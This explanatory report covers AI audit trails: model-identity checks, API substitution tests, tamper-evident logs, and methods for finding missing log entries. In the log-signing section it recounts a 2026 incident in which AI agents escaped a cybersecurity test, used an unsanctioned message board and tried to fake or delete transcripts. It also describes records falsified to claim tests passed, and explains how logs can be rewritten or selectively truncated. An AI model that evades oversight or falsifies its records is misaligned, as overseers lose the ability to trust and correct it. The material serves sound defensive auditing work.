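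Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds on one processor core, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an ordinary list. That is 93 times slower, but still negligible beside a model call, which typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Checking 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events in 2,000 trials, and the check caught every change. As the paper acknowledges, this follows from the design, because each event includes the previous event's hash, so the trials mainly show that the code works as intended. AuditWeave relies on honest recording, so a trail that starts with the wrong model version will still pass every check.

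AuditWeave focuses on the evidence behind a conclusion. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) is more specific about the state of the system. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version, prompts and filters were live, which customers could use the chatbot, and who approved this setup. In many companies, those facts are scattered across configuration files, test trackers and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and exceptions in the same log as technical changes, with shared identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A stricter version could require the log to show an approval before any deployment.

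The bank started from another company's model, so part of the history is in that company's logs, which it may be unwilling to share. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the company publish a signed pointer to the relevant log entry, with a few harmless details such as the model's version and hash. The bank's auditor could then confirm that the two histories connect, but not that the hidden entry is true.

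### One mismatched field

Suppose a company claims that its coding assistant stops 99 percent of requests for malware. Its evidence is a test on 4 August, in which the assistant stopped 991 of 1,000 such requests. The auditor compares the record of that test with one from the public service a week later. (The figures and shortened hashes are invented.)

| Part | Tested, 4 August | Deployed, 11 August |
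| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | a91c… | a91c… |
| Configuration | 5e07… | 5e07… |
| System prompt | 77d2… | 77d2… |
| Tools | c3b8… | c3b8… |
| Surrounding software | 0f4e… | 0f4e… |
| Safeguard filter | 2b6d… | e810… |

Five parts match, but the filter does not. A hash can't distinguish an important change from an extra blank line, so the auditor opens both settings files. The filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1. In the test it blocked requests scoring 0.5 or more, but in the public service it blocks only those scoring 0.8 or more. Perhaps customers had complained that it was blocking harmless requests.

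The company tested a stricter system than the one it deployed, but this doesn't prove the claim false. In the test logs, 60 of the 1,000 requests scored at least 0.5 but less than 0.8. The filter blocked them before they reached the model, so nobody knows how the model would have answered. The deployed assistant would still stop 991 requests if the model refused all 60, but only 931 if it helped with all of them. The evidence therefore supports any figure from 93.1 to 99.1 percent, and the company can narrow this range by running those 60 requests again on the deployed system.

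Zhao gives a similar rule for the claim that a deployed agent is the one its developer documented. The identifiers for the model, its tool definitions and each control must match the versions in use, and they must come from records of actual runs, not just from a settings file.

### A draft standard that stops at the model

A company could follow the US government's draft standard on AI documentation and still leave out a filter that screens its model's output. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), in July as AI 300-1. It covers datasets and models, and defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes such filters.

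The draft requires only one field for a dataset, a set of "identifying descriptors". The model template requires the same field, with enough information to determine whether a model is the one described. That is the right test for an auditor, but the basic template doesn't specify how to meet it. A hash is one possible way. The fields on training and evaluation are optional. The standard would be voluntary, and NIST plans to submit the final version to the international standards process, where others may change it.

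The project could once have covered whole systems, but NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed narrowing its scope to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected that many of the most serious risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems and asked NIST to commit to future work on them. The July draft leaves systems to future work on the grounds that current practice is less mature. Amironesei and Dunietz add that they found no principled way to include some components and exclude others.

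Describing a complete system to the public is understandably difficult, but an auditor needs only a list of versions and hashes to spot the mismatched filter. The draft allows companies to add their own fields, so a company could include such a list and still conform. Zhao has asked NIST for something close to this, a field on what decides whether the model's proposed action takes effect.

### Testing a service from outside

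A customer who reaches a model over the internet can't hash its weights, but can send it questions and compare the answers with those from a service they trust. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with five prompts that each ask the model to choose from a short list of, for example, numbers or colours. Because models choose some options more often than others, the auditor repeats each question, 1,000 times on the trusted service (usually the developer's own) and 50 times on the suspect one.

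Suppose the real model picks the number 7 in 600 of its 1,000 answers, and the suspect service picks it in 15 of 50. If both services ran the same model in the same way, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 30,000 audits. A formula combines the results for the five questions, so one strong mismatch can outweigh several weak ones.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, each posing as every other, for a total of 240 combinations. Even the hardest substitution to detect, Tencent's Hy3 posing as GLM-5.3, gave fairly strong evidence on average. For the four models they studied most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, and an audit cost less than five cents. But a hidden system prompt or a changed sampling setting can also trigger a positive result, which the test can't distinguish from one caused by a different model.

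Mismatches are common among unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in use across 187 academic papers, and checked 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed a test that compares answers with those of known models. At two of the resellers, the answers sold as "GPT-5" most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. To measure the tests' error rates, the researchers built three honest services and three dishonest ones. The matching test wrongly flagged honest services in 3 percent of trials and missed substitutes in 5 percent. A second test, Model Equality Testing, which compares whole samples of text, had a false alarm rate of 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent of substitutes.

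Those error rates hold only for the settings in the experiment. When Lu and colleagues switched off reasoning in an honest service, Model Equality Testing flagged it every time. All six existing tests they tried, including the matching test, wrongly flagged honest providers under at least one permitted setting. Some of the eleven failures may therefore have innocent causes. Zhang and colleagues treat a match to another model as supporting evidence, not proof.

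Collecting more data makes false accusations more common. When Lu and colleagues compared an honest service with a single default setup, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false accusation rate from 23.7 to 37.0 percent. A larger sample makes a test better at detecting any difference, including the real difference between the default setup and an honest service with other settings. Widening the tolerance doesn't solve the problem either, because a margin wide enough to clear every honest service caught only 26.3 percent of substitutes.

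The CertClaim method requires the claim to list the permitted configurations in advance. The auditor collects samples from the real model in each configuration and rejects the claim only if no single configuration can account for all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the false accusation rate from 68.6 to 1.4 percent. Given one honest service and one substitute, CertClaim ranked the substitute as more suspicious over 99 percent of the time on average, while the existing methods averaged below 77 percent. But the auditor needs a full list of permitted configurations, which a provider may not want to give.

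A dishonest provider can also swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that works on models with public weights. The auditor runs the claimed model on their own computer, measures how unlikely that model would be to produce each of the service's replies, adjusts for the service's randomness setting, and counts the replies that remain extreme. On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute, the test caught the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases.

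The method was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. With replies of ordinary length, it caught the older Qwen model 69 percent of the time when one provider served it, but never when the developer's own platform did. Replacing a quarter of the replies raised the latter rate to only 7 percent. This is a serious gap because quietly switching to last year's model is an obvious way to save money.

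The right model may also do less reasoning than the customer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test for this that needs no trusted reference. The test sends a service each puzzle twice, at high and low reasoning effort, in random order. If the service treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better. The score is the money a gambler would have after starting with one dollar and betting each time on the high-effort answer. The service passes if the score reaches 20 dollars, and seven wins in a row would bring it to about 32. A service that treats the two requests alike has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing.

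Of 89 audits of commercial resellers, 20 failed. In nine of these, the model seemed to reason too little, and in 11 it seemed to reason too much, which can raise the bill for customers who pay by the word. A failure is weaker evidence than a pass, because the difference between the two effort levels also changed from week to week at the original source. Seven of the 27 models could not be audited, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Astra solved the hardest puzzles of every type even at low effort, and an audit of Fable would have cost more than ten dollars. The test may therefore become less useful as models improve.

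For a safety audit, the source of the reference answers matters more than any of these error rates. With a closed model, those answers usually come from the developer, so the comparison can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer who tested one model and released another. An auditor could collect reference answers during the safety test itself and put the same questions to the public service after release. Even then, an operator who recognised the questions could send them to the tested model and send everyone else's to a cheaper one. Where a company has hardware that can prove which code it ran, that proof would be stronger evidence.

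### Where the data came from

Datasets need provenance records too. If a company claims that it removed papers on dangerous viruses from its training data, the auditor needs the list of sources, the version of the filter, hashes of the data before and after filtering, and a link from the filtered data to the training run. For a test set, the hash shows whether the company used all the published questions or an easier selection. The NIST draft recommends but does not require the field for a dataset's composition and provenance.

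Published documentation is often wrong. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their origins. Popular hosting sites left out the licence for about 70 percent of datasets, and error rates in the licences exceeded 50 percent. The mistakes often made a licence look more permissive than the dataset's author had intended. Checking the original papers and web pages cut the share with no known licence to about 30 percent.

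A wrong licence is mainly a legal problem, but the licence is one of the easier facts to copy correctly. If records get it wrong, there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate about how someone collected or filtered the data. When a conclusion depends on those details, the auditor should trace them to the original source, even if their copy has a valid signature.

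## How tamper-evident logs work and fail

A record that identifies the right system can still mislead the auditor if someone has edited it. For a finished results file, a single hash can reveal an edit, provided the auditor received the hash before the edit was made. A log is harder to check because it keeps growing, and an auditor who arrives in December never saw what it contained in March. In a *tamper-evident* log, changes to existing entries leave a mismatch that a checker can find.

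A tamper-evident log does not prevent changes. Preventing them requires a medium nobody can rewrite, such as paper. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* mentions Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the record.

### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a *hash chain*. For each new entry, a program hashes the entry together with the previous hash and stores the result:

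h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the new entry, H is the hash function and h(i) is the new hash, which depends on every entry so far.

Suppose a company runs a safety test on three days and logs the number of harmful answers each day. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain of hashes starts from an agreed number, 50.

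| Day | Entry | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 12 | 50 × 31 + 12 = 1,562 | 10 |
| Tuesday | 45 | 10 × 31 + 45 = 355 | 64 |
| Wednesday | 8 | 64 × 31 + 8 = 1,992 | 52 |

An employee later changes Tuesday's 45 to 5. A checker who recalculates Tuesday's hash gets 24, but the log contains 64. If the employee replaces the 64 with 24, the mismatch moves to Wednesday, where the checker now gets 73 instead of 52. The employee can replace that hash too, and then the whole log passes.

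A chain on its own therefore catches only someone who edits an entry and leaves the later hashes alone. To catch a more careful employee, someone outside the company needs to have written down the 52 on Wednesday evening. (With the toy function, the employee could also enter 142 for Tuesday and still get 64, but SHA-256 rules out such substitutes in practice.)

### Merkle trees

To check one old entry in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash between that entry and one they trust. A *Merkle tree* makes this check much shorter. A program hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the *root*, is left. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the program computes ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d), then the root, H(ab, cd).

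To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company sends the auditor that entry with two hashes, d and ab. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, the entry is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

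A similar proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the log grows from four entries to six, and the hash of the new pair is ef. The new root is H(old root, ef), so the company has to send only ef. The auditor, who must have kept the old root, combines it with ef. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Some other log sizes require a few more hashes.

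In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a log around these two proofs. They filled it with 80 million events by replaying four million from their department's servers 20 times. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes, compared with roughly 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The tree nearly doubled the storage, from 14.0 to 27.6 gigabytes. One core of a 2.4 GHz desktop chip of the time handled 1,750 events per second, and they estimated that it could handle 10,500 if other processors did the signing. Speed is therefore a poor reason not to keep such a log today.

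The proofs reveal tampering only if someone checks them, so a company that knows nobody will check a particular root can alter the entries behind it undetected. But random checks are enough to deter repeated tampering. If auditors check one root in ten at random, a company that alters entries behind 20 roots has about a 12 percent chance of escaping detection (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

### Signatures, changing keys, timestamps and checkpoints

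If a company signs the latest hash, outsiders without its key cannot forge a version of the log, and the company cannot easily disown the version it signed. But the company can still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

*Changing keys* protect older entries from an intruder. The standard reference is *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999). In their scheme, the logging computer shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to add an authentication code to each entry, which nobody can produce without that key. Then it hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old one:

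A(j+1) = H(A(j))

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds key 501. They can calculate key 502 from it but not key 500, because nobody knows how to reverse the hash. They therefore cannot forge the older entries. The trusted machine can calculate every key from the first one and check the whole log.

Changing keys only works if the logging computer erases the old ones, and a dishonest company could keep copies. It therefore protects a company from an intruder better than it protects an auditor from the company. It is still useful in AI safety because the intruder may be the AI system. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message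 board, and documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts.

To get a *trusted timestamp*, the company sends a file's hash to an outside authority, which adds the time and signs both. The timestamp proves that the file existed by then. A company that writes a safety sign-off in June cannot get a timestamp from March for it. But it could write the sign-off in March, date it January and have it timestamped in March, because the timestamp shows only the latest date the file could have been made.

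A *checkpoint* is a copy of the log's latest hash, like the 52 in the example, held by a party outside the company's control. It is the most valuable of these additions for an audit because it protects earlier entries even from the company. An hourly checkpoint leaves at most an hour of entries exposed. The auditor should record when each checkpoint arrives, since the company could send one late to gain time to alter entries. Schneier and Kelsey suggest having computers record each other's latest hashes, so that anyone rewriting one log would have to rewrite the others too.

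### Five ways a log can fail

| Failure | In the three-day log | Defence | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone rewrites the chain | Tuesday's entry becomes 5, and the last two hashes become 24 and 73 | A checkpoint from before the rewrite | Changes to entries newer than the last checkpoint |
| Someone cuts off the end | Wednesday's entry disappears, and the other two still match | A checkpoint, or a closing record | Loss of entries newer than the last checkpoint, if the log is still open |
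| The company shows readers different logs | A customer sees 5 for Tuesday, but the regulator sees 45 | Readers compare checkpoints, or the company publishes them in one place | Different versions shown to readers who never compare |
| Someone steals the signing key | The thief signs a new version of all three days | Changing keys, plus timestamps and checkpoints from before the theft | Anything the thief writes afterwards |
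| Someone enters a false figure | An engineer records 5 on Tuesday instead of 45 | A separate record of the same test | An error or lie that is in both records |

Checkers can easily miss a shortened log because the remaining entries are all correct. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the computer ends a log with a closing record and then erases its last key. An intruder who arrives later cannot forge an earlier ending, because that would require an erased key. They also cannot delete the whole file unnoticed, because a trusted machine received the starting key when the log began.

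A company can keep two versions of a log, known as a *fork*, and each version can pass every check on its own. Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who receives a signed root immediately send it to auditors. The auditors then ask the company to prove that the later roots extend the earlier ones, which it cannot do for roots from different versions. This method requires at least one honest auditor.

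Hashing cannot detect that the engineer's 5 was false from the start. An intruder can also falsify an entry just before the program hashes it. Many systems queue new entries before hashing them, and the queue grows when the computer is busy. An intruder can therefore gain time by creating a burst of activity. A record from a separately controlled system, such as the mail gateway in the email example, can expose the false entry. It may also help detect events that nobody logged, which the next section covers.

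### Certificate transparency

The best-known large system of this kind is *certificate transparency*, which protects the web. A browser checks that it has reached the right website by looking at the site's certificate, which a certificate authority has signed. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google's sites, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers developed certificate transparency in response, and its specification was published in 2013. Certificates go into public logs built as Merkle trees, and browsers such as Chrome reject a certificate unless the operators of approved logs have signed a promise to include it. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

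An inclusion proof can show a website owner that one certificate is in the log, but ruling out false certificates requires someone to read all the entries. Google expects only a small number of dedicated auditors to run checks that require downloading a whole dataset.

DigiCert, an American certificate authority, closed two of its logs to new certificates after they failed. In May 2020, attackers exploited a flaw in server-management software and gained access to one log's signing key. In 2021, a single bit flipped in the other log, probably because of a hardware fault, and the signed root no longer matched the entries. DigiCert couldn't correct the error without contradicting a root it had already signed. A mismatch is therefore evidence of a change or an error, but not necessarily of fraud.

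An AI company can't copy the whole system, because its logs contain customer data and trade secrets. But it can publish the roots and show the entries only to its auditor. The public couldn't check what the log contains, but the company couldn't quietly give its auditor one version and a regulator another.

### Two logging systems for AI

Ojewale and colleagues released a small Python library for their audit trail, which records approvals and technical changes in one log. The library writes each event as one line of a file, with a SHA-256 hash that covers the event and the previous event's hash. Training and serving software can add events automatically, and staff enter approvals and exceptions from the command line. A verification program recalculates the hashes and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurred. The paper gives no measurements of speed or storage.

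Ojewale and colleagues overstate what their basic library can do when they write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. The chain starts from a fixed public value, the word "GENESIS", and the hashes use no secret key, so anyone who can write to the file can change an entry and recalculate the rest. A file that has lost its last hundred lines also passes the check. The wider design allows for signatures and outside timestamps but does not require them. Kodathala (2026) acknowledges in *aiAuthZ* that, with a similar chain, someone who could rewrite the whole database would be caught only if an outside party held the latest hash.

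Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, include outside checkpoints in the design. Their system records eight things about each action an agent takes:

- the action the model proposed
- the safety checks on it and their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- what changed as a result
- the information the agent had drawn on
- the software versions
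- who had delegated the task

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because the format differs between providers and some forbid customers from logging it. After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and hashes its root together with the hash from the previous batch. It then writes the result to a public blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain and no single operator can easily rewrite.

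Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead mainly on simulated agents. Each event took a median of about 48 microseconds to record, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Writing the checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. If the agent takes one action per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of entries not yet covered by a checkpoint. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the second network to $22.95.

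They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often each version of the system detected the change.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

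The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, because no later hash covers it. Adding Merkle trees closed that gap because the recorder had already stored a root covering the last batch. The high scores in the first two columns depend on a careless attacker, who must have left the later hashes alone, since recalculating them would have defeated the plain chain every time. An attacker who also replaced the locally stored roots would defeat the Merkle tree version. Only the last column gives much reassurance about a dishonest company, and only for entries that had already reached the blockchain.

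### Whether the checkpoints need a blockchain

The case for a blockchain is strongest when two parties distrust each other and have agreed on nothing in advance. Suppose one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent and the result causes damage. Neither company trusts the other's servers, and they never agreed on a timestamping service. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, only a public blockchain avoids the need to agree on one beforehand.

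| Checkpoint | Whom or what the reader trusts | What the parties must agree on first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash signed by the company | The holder of the signing key | Whose key counts |
| Transparency log, a public log like those for certificates | The log's operator | Which log to use |
| Trusted timestamp | The timestamping authority | Which authority to use |
| Public blockchain | The network's continued operation | Nothing, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues |

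"Nothing" is an overstatement, because the reader still has to know which account on which blockchain belongs to the company, and the company has to publish this somewhere else, for example in a signed document. The blockchain also holds only the hashes. If the company loses or withholds the entries, the hashes show that a log existed but not what was in it. The experiment included no timestamping service or transparency log, so it couldn't show that a blockchain works better than either.

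Brömme also proposes a blockchain, chiefly because its operators are independent of the system that runs the agents, but concedes that timestamping services and transparency logs may offer similar properties under different trust assumptions. A log that the company runs itself would not, because readers would still have to trust the company even if the software only allows additions. Brömme warns that fees and network delays can affect the order of checkpoints on a blockchain, so the log needs its own sequence numbers to show which event came first.

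Most safety audits don't need a blockchain, because the company and its auditor already have a contract, which can name a timestamping authority or require the company to send the auditor a hash every hour. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or transparency log may be better when the parties have agreed on an auditor. A blockchain could be more useful to a court that examined the log years later and suspected the company and its auditor of colluding, though a timestamp from an established authority would be nearly as useful.

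### What the draft standards ask for

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it does not require the logs to be cryptographically protected. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, are trying to specify such details.

Kasselman, Lombardo and four colleagues (2026) propose rules in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* for how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. The six work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. Under their July draft, audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". Each record must identify the agent, the user it acted for (if any), the tool or resource, the requested action, the decision on it, the time, and any risk assessment that influenced the decision. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it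 with its own version, which is not yet a standard.

The July draft does not specify how to make the records tamper-evident or whose tampering must be detectable. A hash chain on the company's own server might satisfy the wording, even though the company could rewrite the chain.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a separate draft submitted by an individual, gives a more detailed format. Every record must contain the previous record's hash. If a policy check blocks an agent's decision, the system must log this before the action would have run, because a record written afterwards is no evidence that the check stopped anything. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional in the basic format, so a company could follow it and still rewrite the whole log without detection, unless someone outside the company held a recent hash.

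## Whether the log is complete

An outside checkpoint stops a company from quietly rewriting its log, but it doesn't show that the company logged everything. A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed its recorded entries, and *completeness* if every relevant event has an entry. Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints protect only integrity. An event that nobody logged leaves no gap in a hash chain, because the next entry follows the last one recorded.

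Log entries often go missing without any tampering. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) compares several systems that record what AI agents do. Open Policy Agent, a program that decides whether other software may take an action, holds its decision log in memory and drops the oldest entries when the memory fills up. NovaFabric drops events when it can't reach the server that collects them, because its designers decided that logging must never delay the agent. Even Agent Flight Recorder, which uses blockchain checkpoints, does not guarantee that every event reaches it. A *fail-closed* system instead refuses to act if it can't write the record. This suits auditors, but it means that a fault in the logger stops the agent.

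An AI system may remove traces of its own misbehaviour, so it should not be able to write to the only record of its actions.

### Two worlds with the same log

If the auditee wrote all the records, checking them cannot establish that the log is complete. Zhao proves this by comparing two cases. Suppose a company claims that its agent never acts without permission. In the first case, the agent took two actions, both with permission, and the log lists both. In the second, it also took a third action without permission, which nobody logged, so the auditor reads the same two entries in both cases.

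Zhao calls a decision rule *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Whenever the claim is true, there is another possible world with one extra violation and exactly the same log. A rule applied to the same log must give the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with the extra violation, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". A longer log doesn't help, because the extra violation could be missing from it too. Signatures and checkpoints don't help either, because the company would sign the same entries in both worlds and the checkpoint would hold the same hash.

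The proof assumes that the company may leave actions out of the log but never invents any. Dropping that assumption would only make the auditor's position worse. The soundness requirement is more debatable because it means the rule can never be wrong, whereas auditors normally accept a small chance of error. An auditor who had inspected the logging software and watched it run might reasonably conclude that unlogged actions were unlikely, but the log would add nothing to the confidence gained from that inspection.

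### The Hearsay experiment

The *harness*, the software that runs an agent and passes messages between the model and its tools, usually also writes the log of the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 harnesses and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the harness itself.

They then tested what a hash chain would add by applying one to the record kept by aider, a coding assistant, and making aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which stated that every test had passed. Meanwhile, a separate program kept its own ledger of the messages between aider and the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed.

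All 28 falsified records passed the hash chain check. Comparing the records with the outside ledger exposed all 28 falsehoods and flagged none of 28 unaltered aider records.

The hash chain's result was never in doubt, because the harness wrote falsehoods from the start. The researchers also knew what they had falsified. This experiment is therefore a clear demonstration of the principle but a poor guide to how an auditor would fare with an unfamiliar record. Dai and colleagues ran harder tests for that, in which they altered one item in each record:

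| Test | Altered records detected | Clean records flagged for an invented or changed item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five harnesses, records new to the checks | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the first row makes the check look more accurate than it was. The check flagged 37 clean records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, and they added more exemptions after reading the results. The second and third rows don't have this problem.

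The comparison also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also dropped calls with settings it didn't accept. In one set of 28 runs, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records. The missing calls affected 19 of the runs, though each record looked complete and orderly.

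Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second one. The best of three AI models flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the clean ones. Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked the same model directly whether a record was faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

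Dai and colleagues also gave a model the checking rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts using newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record passed, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter version, which generally lets each ledger entry match only one record entry, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

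In another experiment, the harness also gave the model false information by changing the result of a failed software test before the model saw it, so the ledger's copy of the messages contained the same false result. The ledger of processes still exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened, because the operating system had logged that the software test failed.

The experiments covered 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, all run by one operator. That operator has to be honest, because whoever controls the ledger can falsify it. For one set of runs, the researchers compared their ledger with the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all matched. This check would be weaker in an audit of an AI developer, because the developer is its own model provider and may also own the computers that keep the ledger. If the developer holds every copy, the auditor again cannot tell Zhao's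 two worlds apart.

### A second writer

An *independent record* is a record of the same events written by someone the auditee does not control. The best place to keep one is a point that every relevant action must pass through, like the mail gateway in the email example. To check a claim about how many safety tests a company ran, an auditor might compare the test log with a cloud provider's bills, which would at least show computing time that the log doesn't account for.

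Suppose an AI agent buys supplies with a company card, and its log lists 998 purchases in March while the bank's statement lists 1,000. The totals nearly agree, but when the auditor matches purchases by transaction number, only 990 appear in both.

| Where the purchase appears | Number | Possible explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log and statement | 990 | The purchase happened and the agent logged it |
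| Statement only | 10 | The agent left it out, the logger failed, or a person used the card |
| Log only | 8 | The agent invented it, the payment failed, or the bank processed it in April |

The auditor has to match in both directions to find all 18. Matching the statement to the log tests completeness, while matching the log to the statement tests what accountants call *occurrence*, whether the recorded events happened. Financial auditors routinely do both, tracing confirmations from customers and banks into a company's books to look for missing entries, and tracing entries back to outside sources to look for invented ones.

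Like the unlogged email in the earlier example, the ten unlogged purchases are a reason to investigate but don't yet contradict a claim about what the agent did. If the bank gave the agent its own card, the auditor could rule out the third explanation. Zhao wants official guidance to recommend that every company name a second writer for each kind of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. The second record should contain only the fields needed for the comparison, because it creates privacy risks of its own.

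### How much a clean sample proves

Where both records are digital and share an identifier, a computer can match every event. Otherwise the auditor may have to take a sample. Suppose they choose 300 events at random from the outside record and find all of them in the company's log. If the true share missing from the log is p, the chance of a result this clean is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the upper limit:

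(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If all 300 sampled outside events appear in the log, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 1 percent of the outside events are missing from it. When no sampled events are missing, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 events. If one of the 300 is missing, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

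The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The auditor chose the events at random. A company that picks the events, or can guess which ones the auditor will pick, can make sure that those are in the log.
- The log was already fixed, ideally by a checkpoint, before the company learned which events were in the sample. Otherwise it could add the missing ones.
- The outside record contains every relevant event. If a tenth of the agent's purchases go through a second card, the sample reveals nothing about them.
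- The matching is reliable. Two purchases of the same item at the same price need transaction numbers to tell them apart.

Even when all four hold, the result limits only the number of missing events, and a company that wants to hide something may need to omit very few. If it left out the five most damaging events of 50,000, a random sample of 300 would have only a 3 percent chance of including any of them. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting careless logging than selective omission. An auditor who suspects concealment should match every event in the riskiest categories, even if this is tedious.

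### When every record has gaps

Numbering entries can reveal some losses without a complete outside record. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes this for systems in which several agents work together. It places separate recorders at five points, such as calls to the model and messages between agents, and each recorder numbers its entries in order. If entry 41 comes right after entry 39, entry 40 is missing. But an action that bypasses the recorder never gets a number, so it leaves no gap.

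A statistical method called *capture-recapture*, which biologists use to count wild animals, can estimate how many actions are missing from all of several incomplete logs. Suppose one log has 80 actions, another has 60, and 48 are in both. The second log contains 48 of the first log's 80 actions, or 60 percent. If it also contains 60 percent of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two logs contain 92 different actions between them, so about eight are in neither.

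Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this on replayed agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that carried the logs. The method gave a range meant to contain the true number of actions 95 percent of the time, and it did in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs because of problems with their records. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to just under the 90 percent target set in advance.

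Besides the two ordinary logs, the method needed a record of what the agent had left behind at the end, such as changed data and sent messages. Without that record, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

An auditor should not use capture-recapture against a company suspected of hiding things. The method works only if the actions missing from one log are about as likely as any others to appear in another. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end-of-session record couldn't show, and the estimated range contained the true number only 19 percent of the time. The range was hardly wider than before, so an auditor couldn't have detected the problem from the result. Deliberately removing incriminating entries causes this kind of loss.

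### Missing data in two crash investigations

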